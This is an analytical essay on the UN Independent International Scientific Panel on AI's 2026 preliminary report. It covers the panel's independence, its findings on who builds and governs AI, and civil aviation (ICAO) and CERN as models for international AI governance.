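The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio of Canada is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's best-known prize, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel had four months to produce something for the Geneva meeting.

Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June how the Panel worked (transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The Panel picked seven themes, from the science of AI to child safety, and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. They could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say. The whole Panel met online every week.

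The members met in person only once, for three days in Madrid in April. There they created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members were soon attending two or three meetings a week. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) records more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half.

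This is very fast for an international assessment, so the Panel called the result preliminary. Its first full annual report is due in 2027. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might also set up a way to consult experts and others outside its membership.

The Preliminary Report represents "a broad consensus" among the members, and no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably should be "unanimous".

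Ressa described the outcome differently, telling reporters on 1 July that the report was the minimum all the members agreed on, and that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This doesn't quite fit the disclaimer, because members would have nothing to reject in a minimum they all accepted. It also doesn't follow from the process she described, in which 40 people with different views build towards the centre. A text from the centre will be too mild for the most worried members, but it may be too alarming for the least worried. Without a record of who disagreed about what, readers can't tell how far the published text is from either group's views.

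### Money, staff and safeguards

The resolution gave the Panel no new budget. Guterres had to find staff within existing UN resources, and the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Four donors gave money or help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The Panel's secretariat writes that the work would have been impossible without them. Bengio asked governments in June to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid.

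Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat. But according to Oweke, governments were unwilling to give his office the job and wanted a wider group of UN agencies to share it, partly because those agencies compete for money and mandates. Nine rapporteurs did come from other bodies, including ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office, and three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing.

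The drafting staff report to the Panel on the content and wording of its work, and to their university only on administrative matters. The UN does not say the same of the rapporteurs, but its FAQ says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

Each member has the legal status of a UN expert on mission and has declared that they will not seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Members must also follow UN regulations on conduct and disclose conflicts of interest.

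### Has the Panel shown that it is independent?

One week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that these safeguards were not enough. The five researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, published the piece in Tech Policy Press, where Finlay's essay had also appeared. They disclosed that Dignum had sat on the advisory body that first proposed the Panel. The editors added that the Omidyar Network had also funded Tech Policy Press.

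The researchers said they had no evidence that outside interests had taken control of the Panel, but they objected that readers have to take its independence on trust. The report names the donors but not the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, or any conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. They also found it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on three high-income governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth.

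The researchers' case is strongest on declarations of interest. The UN already has them, because candidates had to submit them with their nominations, so publishing a version would take little work. Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The researchers want the UN Panel to follow the more open example and to set up a committee that can exclude members from discussions where they have a stake. This seems a modest request, given that four members are employed by large technology companies.

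They also wanted to know how the Panel reaches its conclusions, what it counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. The UK had asked for much the same thing in February. In its *EU Statement* (2026) of 19 June, the European Union asked the co-chairs how they dealt with scientific disagreements and with members' ties to technology companies and laboratories. It also asked for safeguards to keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations. The report, published twelve days later, describes the meetings but contains no such procedures. In fairness, the members had only a few months and had to write their rules from scratch, which won't be the case for the 2027 report.

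The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and the report has a page on scientific independence that includes the promise to take no instructions. The critics therefore overstate their case when they write that neither the report nor the Panel's founding documents address independence from industry or from states. On paper, the Panel also has the final say over what it publishes, though the critics call it unclear whether governments can filter its work. The resolution gives governments no such power, and the UN's FAQ rules out approval by the UN itself.

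It is less clear who sets the Panel's agenda. Bengio said the Panel chose its own themes, but in the Preliminary Report it also offers to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Tucker and colleagues noticed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members, while existing harms are covered in less depth. That emphasis could come from a sound judgement about what matters most or from the Panel's membership. The Panel could answer the criticism by publishing how it ranked its topics.

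The researchers' other main objection is that the Panel relies on developers' results for some of its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers often test their own systems. The Panel may have had little choice, since companies hold much of the data, but it could still have explained how it accounted for their stake in the results.

### The climate panel's different bargain

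The designers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the obvious comparison, made almost the opposite choice about governments. Its scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, but governments help choose the questions, review the drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | Climate panel | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Governments help to define them | Panel chose its own themes for the first report |
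| Summary | Governments approve every line | No government approval |
| Rules of procedure | All member governments decide | Panel decides |
| Time for an assessment | Six to seven years | One year, after a first report in four months |
| Members' interests | Confidential disclosure, reviewed by a standing committee | Compulsory disclosure, not published with the report |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a chance to weaken findings they dislike. Tucker and colleagues consider it the most serious problem for the climate panel's independence, and Oweke notes that approval has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. The UN Panel on AI has more freedom, but no government has committed to accepting its findings.

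In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle option, an advisory council that could amend the text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority. This was meant to encourage political support without letting one objector block the report. The Assembly did not adopt the idea.

Speed is another reason to keep governments out of the drafting. A report on AI that took six years would describe outdated systems. The data in the Preliminary Report ran only to May, and Ressa said on 1 July that May already felt like a while ago. But the long climate report cycles also allow for extensive review, and the UN Panel had no time for review on that scale.

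During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, Oweke writes, and they largely got their way. They had a good scientific reason, but the outcome matters for Finlay's case for inclusive governance. The Panel includes experts from many places but gives governments a much smaller role than most of them had asked for.

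### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

At the press briefing on 1 July, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. An Al Jazeera correspondent pointed to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, on which the US government had lifted export controls the night before. He asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release.

Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's job. According to the United Nations automatic transcript, he said they would make its work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that facts are different from preferences and get distorted when people mix the two. He gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that a report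 without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and that the prescribing would begin in Geneva the following week.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the climate panel had spent decades describing the science and it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue existed to look for agreement on policy, and that scientists could take part in policy debates outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

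The co-chairs' reasoning is sound up to a point, since China and the United States are more likely to read the same report if it doesn't tell either of them to change its laws. But no panel can avoid value judgements, because its members must decide which subjects are relevant to policy. This panel also comes close to making recommendations when it writes that more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists "are needed", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them.

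The Panel has no power to govern, which limits what Finlay can show by contrasting it with the lunch at Évian. The governments and companies at the lunch are free to ignore its findings. The UN's counterpart to the lunch is the Global Dialogue, where governments meet to discuss policy. According to the UN's FAQ, the Dialogue has no power to regulate either.

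## What the UN report found about who builds and governs AI

Finlay published her essay on the same day as the Preliminary Report and cited none of its findings. Several of them, on who builds AI and who takes part in making the rules, are directly relevant to her argument. The United Nations (2026) announced the report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Most of its figures come from earlier studies.

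### Who builds AI

In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. A cluster is a large group of linked chips for training and running models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues.

The Panel took its figures on AI models from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies produced 91% of all these models.

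These numbers are imprecise. They leave out clusters that owners keep secret, and a cluster's location doesn't establish who controls it. The count of notable models depends on a judgment about which models qualify, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a major one. China had a third of the notable models but only 15% of the computing power, so neither figure alone is a good measure of a country's strength in AI. Still, the two leaders are so far ahead of everyone else that better data would be unlikely to change that finding.

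Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. Citing a 2025 paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the Panel names three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market in their field. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs them. Only Nvidia is American, and France invited none of the three to the lunch at Évian.

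The 91% figure is the most useful to Finlay because, as the Panel points out, private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new models. The national figures fit her account less well. Six of the seven G7 countries belong to the group that produced only 13 notable models, so most of the G7 leaders she called powerful govern countries that depend heavily on technology from other countries.

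### The 118 countries outside the main forums

A country that builds little AI can still help to write the rules. But according to the UN Panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. The Panel cites UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which put it more exactly. In UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), the 118 are the countries that are party to none of these seven initiatives:

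- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group (2022)
- a G7 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from an AI safety summit in the UK (2023)
- a ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

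UNCTAD did not do the counting. It credits the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel. That body published the figure in its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), with a breakdown by region:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
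| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

The result depended on which forums the advisory body counted. It left out the UN's own work, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO's member states and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. If it had counted the General Assembly, the number would have been close to zero. It also left out regional initiatives and did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as taking part. The exclusion of existing UN forums matters because the body was arguing for a new one.

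The advisory body labelled the seven as non-UN initiatives. UNCTAD's June 2025 policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, kept the label, but the Panel dropped it a year later. The Panel also changed "party to none" to "not engaged", although a government can attend a summit without signing anything. The figure was also out of date by then, because the latest of the seven initiatives dates from 2024 and the count misses the later AI summits in Paris and New Delhi.

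UNCTAD concludes that G7 members largely drive the seven initiatives. That conclusion partly follows from the choice of initiatives. Only the G7 countries belong to all seven, but one of the seven is a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined. Without that statement, the number of countries in none of the initiatives would still be 118.

Every country in the Western group had joined at least one initiative, while 48 of 54 African countries had joined none. Some of the 118 countries outside every initiative have substantial AI activity. Slides accompanying the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* list nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

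Power over AI is therefore concentrated among the countries that build notable models and among those that join governance initiatives, and the two groups only partly overlap. The United States builds the most notable models and has joined every initiative on the list. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK have also joined every initiative but build few of the models.

### Access to AI and influence over it

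The UN Panel counts the capacity to influence how AI develops as part of the AI divide, which people often describe too narrowly, in its view, as a gap between those who can use AI and those who can't. That capacity depends on computing infrastructure, skilled people, and a government that understands the technology well enough to regulate it. The Panel warns that a country relying on foreign models and infrastructure may be able to use AI but have little say over its standards, its safeguards, or how well it suits local needs.

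AI that fits local needs poorly can be dangerous. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has 7 to 9 million speakers. Translation software working with it has mistaken smallpox for syphilis and gonorrhoea for diabetes, and has told patients on an antibiotic drip that they were receiving insecticides. The Panel took these examples from a 2025 study by Nigatu and colleagues.

A clinic in northern Ethiopia that uses such a translator has access to AI, but to have influence it would need someone who can test the system on medical Tigrinya and either correct the errors or persuade the developer to do so. The Panel gives no error rate, so the examples show how serious the mistakes can be but not how common they are.

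The Panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, which supports the point Bogantes Zamora made in Geneva. A shortage of digital text only partly explains this. By one estimate the Panel cites, more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for AI to serve them properly.

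Local developers may also be able to outperform foreign ones. An AI assistant in one national health app was 93% accurate in assessing patients at first contact, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. A single comparison can't show that local development caused the difference, but more such evidence would help a health ministry decide whether to build or buy.

Rich countries can also lack influence. People in Canada and France had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 until Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and their governments had no say in whether that access continued.

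The Panel writes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. A delegate from one of those countries could attend every session in Geneva and still have to rely on a developer's account of what its model can do. Inclusive governance would therefore need funding for technical staff as well as travel.

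### McNeil's objection to the UN's approach

The UN wants many more countries to use AI. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026), a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada, argues that this will strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. McNeil writes that spreading AI quickly takes data centres, cloud services and expertise, and that much of the investment would have to come from the private sector. A country could build data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models, which would give it more AI without necessarily giving it more control over it.

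McNeil has the same worry about the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed to help countries build capacity. If large technology companies contribute computing access, models and training, the fund may tie poorer countries more closely to those companies. He thinks spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals, and that the UN treats exclusion from the AI economy as the problem when it should also ask who controls it.

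Companies have already made offers of this sort. At a UN summit in September 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced $120 million for AI education and training worldwide, according to the United Nations slides. Such training may be useful, but it doesn't give anyone a say in how Google develops its models.

McNeil is less fair to the Panel. He criticises it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but its mandate rules out recommendations. He also calls the fund the Panel's proposed response, although the Panel attributed the proposal to Guterres and wrote only that it may help.

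The best reply to his main argument is that dependence is a matter of degree, and doing without AI has drawbacks too. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An existing care network followed up with the patients who needed treatment, and they benefited regardless of who owned the software.

Fudan University in Shanghai published the commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) two weeks before McNeil's article. According to the commentary, support from richer countries is a realistic path because they have most of the computing power, data, talent and money, but that support should bring shared capacity, transparent governance and shared ownership.

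Those conditions would answer McNeil. They suggest judging the Global Fund by whether a country that takes its money can then inspect its AI systems, change suppliers or refuse a bad offer. Paying Tigrinya speakers to build medical data sets and test translations would pass, but free credits for one company's cloud service probably would not. McNeil shows only that the fund could deepen dependence. The risk is still real, because it will be hard for a fund that relies on voluntary contributions to turn away the companies with the most to give.

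### Would wider participation produce better rules?

The UN Panel documents concentration and exclusion, but it has no evidence that wider participation leads to better rules. The rules might not improve even if all 118 countries joined every forum. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and finds that few come with any measure of their real-world effect and that the evidence that they work "remains thin". Without better evidence, researchers can't tell whether rules written by many countries work better than those written by a few.

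Other UN bodies have argued that inclusion makes governance more effective. In 2024 the UN advisory body on AI wrote that AI governance must be global to be effective, partly to stop countries from competing by lowering their standards on safety and rights. UNCTAD warned that excluding developing countries could make global governance less legitimate and less effective.

The worry about falling standards is plausible, but it concerns how many countries follow a rule, and a small group could write a rule that everyone later adopts. Governments may be more willing to follow rules they helped write, but this needs to be tested. Researchers could start with UNESCO's recommendation, because it is a global standard and governments have had five years to act on it. They could compare its effects with those of the OECD's principles. The Panel is planning a brief on governance instruments and how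 to evaluate them, which could include this comparison.

The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on whether including people from the 118 countries improves the rules, because under the all-affected principle they have a claim to be heard either way.

The Panel is also cautious about the UN's own role. It lists the places where developers, governments and scientists already talk, including the AI summits, standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and considers each of them partial and ad hoc. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". The platform would be continuous and open to all countries, but it would complement the existing venues, so meetings like the one at Évian could continue.

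The Panel also assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale. That view might be expected of a UN body, but the Panel doesn't support it by comparing the UN's record with that of other forums.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss the chance to act. The UN Panel calls this the evidence dilemma, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Bengio.

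The pace of AI development makes the dilemma worse. In one study the Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year, the planned interval between the Panel's main reports.

Finlay calls investment in an international scientific consensus "an important first step". She doesn't ask governments to stop making rules in the meantime, so on a charitable reading, she wants them to start building the science now and govern with what they have until it improves. If she means instead that governments should agree on the science before they make rules, the dilemma is a serious objection. Consensus takes longer than evidence because a large group of experts must accept a result after researchers produce it.

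Even then, governments can't always wait for the science before making rules. Companies hold much of the evidence, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so governments may need rules to get the rest. For example, the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Lawmakers can impose that duty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the reports would help scientists find out.

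The right time to adopt other rules depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. In June the US government restricted two models on evidence it did not publish, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. This harmed customers, but mostly temporarily. By contrast, a government that waited for proof that AI could help someone start a pandemic might not get it until a pandemic had started. The Panel says the extent of this risk is still poorly understood, so a consensus could be years away. Where waiting could be disastrous, governments have good reason to act early, preferably with temporary rules that they must review as the evidence improves.

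On the day of the launch, Guterres expressed both sides of the dilemma governments face. In the United Nations press release, he said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". At the launch, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, he told governments, "do not wait". The two statements are compatible only if a partial understanding is enough to start governing. Fudan University likewise advises governments neither to wait until the problems are fully exposed nor to act hastily without common evidence. This advice is sensible when there is time to follow it, but the dilemma arises because governments may have to act sooner.

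The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This view is hard to reconcile with the Panel's own finding that there is little evidence on whether those instruments work.

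## Civil aviation as a model for shared rules

Civil aviation is Finlay's first example of countries solving a shared problem together. She writes that it became the world's safest form of transport because governments "chose to build it together". In her account, they established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, in 1944. It replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework and contributed to a sharp fall in accident rates.

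Finlay has the history broadly right, though not all the details, but the cause of the fall is harder to establish. ICAO is also an odd example of shared science because its main job is to write rules, which the UN Panel may not even recommend.

### What governments agreed in Chicago

In 1944 the United States called a conference in Chicago on the future of civil aviation. It invited its wartime allies, countries associated with them, and neutral states in Europe and Asia, according to ICAO's *Invitation of the United States of America to the Conference*. This excluded Germany and Japan. ICAO says 54 of the 55 invited states attended, and 52 signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) on 7 December. But ICAO's *List of Delegates* includes only 52 governments. The count of 54 probably includes the Danish and Thai ministers in Washington, whom the United States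 invited in a personal capacity.

The Soviet Union was invited but stayed away. It objected to the presence of Switzerland, Portugal and Spain, which it accused of years of hostile policy, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944). Six Soviet delegates had already reached Winnipeg when they turned back, Time reported. The Soviet Union was still missing from the list of parties in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which runs to the end of 1965. Only four African governments sent delegates to Chicago (Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa), because European powers ruled most of the continent. The conference was much broader than the lunch at Évian but included far fewer countries than the 193 that now belong to ICAO.

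Governments agreed in 1944 to create ICAO, and a provisional body began work in June 1945. According to ICAO, the permanent organization came into being on 4 April 1947, after 26 countries had ratified the Convention, and became a UN agency that October.

The patchwork that ICAO replaced was already partly international. Governments had signed a treaty on air navigation in Paris in 1919 and another on commercial aviation in Havana in 1928, and Article 80 of the Chicago Convention required members to leave both. The members of an earlier international commission, ICAN, dissolved it and named ICAO as its successor. According to *Back to the Future*, published by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, ten subcommittees in Chicago drafted the technical annexes in a few weeks. The 25 years of international practice they could build on probably helped, but AI has no comparable body of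 tested rules.

Takada's *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* describes a sharp confrontation at Chicago between the Americans and the British over aviation policy. The Convention left much of the commercial question open, because under Article 6 an airline still needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. Governments could share technical rules while still competing for routes. That is encouraging for AI, where the United States and China are unlikely to stop competing.

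### How an ICAO standard works

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Convention, and a new one typically takes about two years, according to ICAO. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority sets out the drafting stages, and the Chicago Convention contains most of the legal ones:

1. ICAO's Council, or one of its committees or panels, accepts a proposal for a new standard.
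2. The Air Navigation Commission, made up of 19 technical experts, examines the proposal. Member states and international organisations comment on a draft.
3. The Council, on which 36 states sit, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
4. The standard takes effect, usually within three months, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval.
5. Each government puts the standard into its own rules, and its own regulator licenses pilots and inspects airlines.
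6. Under Article 38, a government that finds the standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO then tells every other member.
7. ICAO audits how well each government oversees aviation, and publishes the results.

Twenty-four governments can adopt a standard for 193, and it would take 97 to block it, though ICAO describes its standards as the product of consensus. The full Assembly elects the Council, with one vote per state. It must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport and to every major region. This rule openly gives more influence to countries that fly a lot.

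The Convention also bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council. The UN Panel, which only reviews evidence, has no equivalent rule, but an AI body with ICAO's powers would need one.

Article 38 lets governments depart from a standard if they disclose the difference. A regulator in Chile can find out where Indonesian practice differs from ICAO's and decide whether that matters. This disclosure rule is a good model for AI because it produces useful information even when governments disagree.

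The audits show how far practice can lag behind the rules. They cover a country's aviation laws, inspectors, technical expertise and enforcement systems. The worldwide average score in 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO, and a main weakness was a shortage of qualified technical staff. Most countries also lack the experts to assess frontier models, so even if an AI agency wrote excellent standards, few members might be able to apply them.

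### Who can ground an airline

ICAO cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains. It has some power in formal disputes between states, but this is no substitute for routine safety enforcement. If the Council rules that an airline is violating a final decision in such a dispute, members must keep that airline out of their airspace, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state that defaults.

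Most of the pressure to comply with ICAO's minimum standards comes from governments that control access to large markets. Article 33 obliges countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them meet those standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' oversight meets them. If a country fails, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the US, even those that maintain their aircraft well. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes related policies in the European Union and China.

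A government can also act alone after an accident. In 2015 the UK stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter flight from there to St Petersburg crashed in the Sinai desert. Other countries may follow a decision like that, while ICAO investigates and suggests improvements.

Nearly every country helps make aviation's rules, but much of the enforcement comes from a few rich markets. If the United States and the European Union stopped checking compliance, ICAO would still have its 12,000 standards and its audit reports, but a government with a poor score would have much less to lose.

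### What happened to accident rates

Finlay gives no accident figures. ICAO counts accidents on scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, publishes a separate count (IATA, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO: accidents per million departures | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| ICAO: fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| ICAO: fatal accidents per million departures | 0.27 | 0.11 |
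| ICAO: deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 |
| IATA: accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| IATA: fatal accidents | 7 | 8 |

According to ICAO, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% in 2025, from about one per 3.7 million departures to one per 9 million, but deaths per billion passengers rose by a fifth, to 78. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 260 of the year's 387 deaths came from one crash, that of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June. Without that crash, the death rate would have been about 26 per billion passengers.

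The two organisations also disagree about whether fatal accidents went up or down. In 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents of all kinds and IATA counted 51, on roughly the same number of flights, so they must be counting different things. Aviation has had common standards for about 80 years and its two best-known safety counts still differ this much, so agreed measurement for AI may take longer than Finlay hopes.

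The fall in the accident rate that Finlay has in mind took decades, so it can't be judged well from a couple of years. The rate was lower in 2023, at 1.87 accidents per million departures, than in either of the next two years, but ICAO (2025) still describes the long-term trend as continuous improvement. It is harder to determine how much of that improvement came from common rules.

In its own history, ICAO credits airlines and manufacturers for technological progress, alongside its standards. Trager and colleagues, who interviewed a senior British aviation safety official, write that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports rather than ICAO.

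More reliable engines would have prevented crashes under any treaty, but the safety benefits of radar, pilot training and accident investigation are harder to separate from those of the rules. Radar is more useful to controllers when pilots from every country follow the same procedures, and ICAO sets minimum standards for pilots' licences. Under Article 26, a country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident must hold an inquiry, let the aircraft's home country send observers, and give that country the findings. Regulators in one country can then learn of a fault that investigators discovered in another.

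Almost every country has joined ICAO, so researchers have no good comparison group for measuring its effect on safety. They could check whether accidents fell faster where audit scores improved most, but richer countries tend to have newer aircraft as well as more inspectors, which would make the effect of oversight hard to isolate. Finlay's phrase "contributing to" fairly describes ICAO's role, but her claim that aviation became the safest form of transport *because* governments built it together goes further than the evidence.

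### A proposal for an AI version

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO and on similar bodies for shipping and money laundering. Two of the report's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The new organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, and the scheme would work like this:

1. Participating governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. They leave out military and intelligence systems.
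2. Each government licenses its own developers, large data centres and most powerful models. One suggested threshold for a model is more than 10²⁴ computing operations.
3. The organisation checks whether a country has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them. A small country could ask it to monitor companies on the country's behalf.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

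The paper suggests making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often leave punishing rule-breakers to others, but here a country that failed to enforce them would lose its own certification. In support, the paper cites a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. It also acknowledges that if one large market left, others might follow, and the scheme could weaken or collapse.

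Tying trade to compliance would give common AI rules the force that Finlay's proposals lack, though perhaps at a cost to inclusion. The report calls for all UN members to have some input, but accepts that a small group of countries may have to start. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that this could mean just a few major players, whereas 52 governments were the first to sign the civil aviation convention at Chicago. Countries that joined later would have their trade depend on rules they had not written.

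### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

An airworthiness certificate belongs to a particular aircraft, which has to land somewhere, and officials can inspect it there. The Chicago Convention requires the certificate to list every way in which the aircraft fell short of the international standard, and an aircraft with any such shortfall needs permission to enter another country. It would be useful to attach a similar list of known failings to an AI model.

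It is much less clear what the certificate would cover. A developer can change a model after testing, and a customer can connect it to tools that the testers never tried. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Certifying countries instead of models avoids part of this problem, but import bans would be hard to enforce. If a carmaker used an uncertified model to write its braking software, a customs officer inspecting the car could not tell. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

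Aviation also learns from crashes, which are hard to miss and easy to count. Some AI failures are just as visible, but a bad translation in a clinic may go unnoticed. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), using data from an OECD monitor, reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The rise could reflect more dangerous systems, more use or better reporting. Without a count of how often people used AI, these figures can't be converted into a rate like accidents per million departures. Learning from the first disaster would also be too late if that disaster were an AI-assisted pandemic.

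AI also changes faster than ICAO writes standards. ICAO typically needs two years for one standard. At the doubling rates the UN Panel cites, the software tasks that AI can complete would become 11 to 64 times as long in that time. The original Convention exempted aircraft types whose prototypes went to regulators within three years of a new airworthiness standard. With the same grace period, an AI developer could release several generations of models under the old rules.

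Governments can partly avoid this problem by regulating procedures. A duty to test a model before release, or to report serious incidents, goes out of date more slowly than a limit on the model's size. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to keep adjusting their computing threshold because such limits go out of date.

The largest difference between aviation and AI may be in what the leading countries want. Trager and colleagues believe the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly similar interests in aviation but somewhat divergent ones in AI regulation. For example, a government might use inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the new organisation should belong to the UN, and suggest that the countries with the most advanced AI might need a greater say in running it.

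Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the twelve authors, later co-led the World Internet Conference report with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That report, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, calls for a global framework centred on the UN. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States, by contrast, voted against the UN Panel's membership, and the standards body Hassabis suggested at Évian would be US-led.

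ICAO managed for decades without the Soviet Union, so an AI agency might not need every great power at the start. But ICAO did have the United States, which called the Chicago conference and whose regulator later gave ICAO's standards much of their force. Most of the leading AI companies are also based there, and a trade ban by other countries would pressure those companies only if they needed their foreign customers more than the customers needed them.

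## CERN, the human genome and the case for open science

CERN, Finlay's second historical example, suits an argument about science better than ICAO does, because it doesn't make rules. Governments share the cost of its particle colliders near Geneva. Finlay mentions it in one sentence, as proof of what is possible when nations choose shared scientific infrastructure "over national competition". Her third proposal asks governments to build infrastructure for open science. She writes that transparency "doesn't slow progress" and supports the proposal with the examples of the human genome, climate models and protein structures.

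### Who belongs to CERN

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in 1954. CERN's stated purpose is "collaboration among European States" in pure research. Under the convention, it cannot do work for military needs and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

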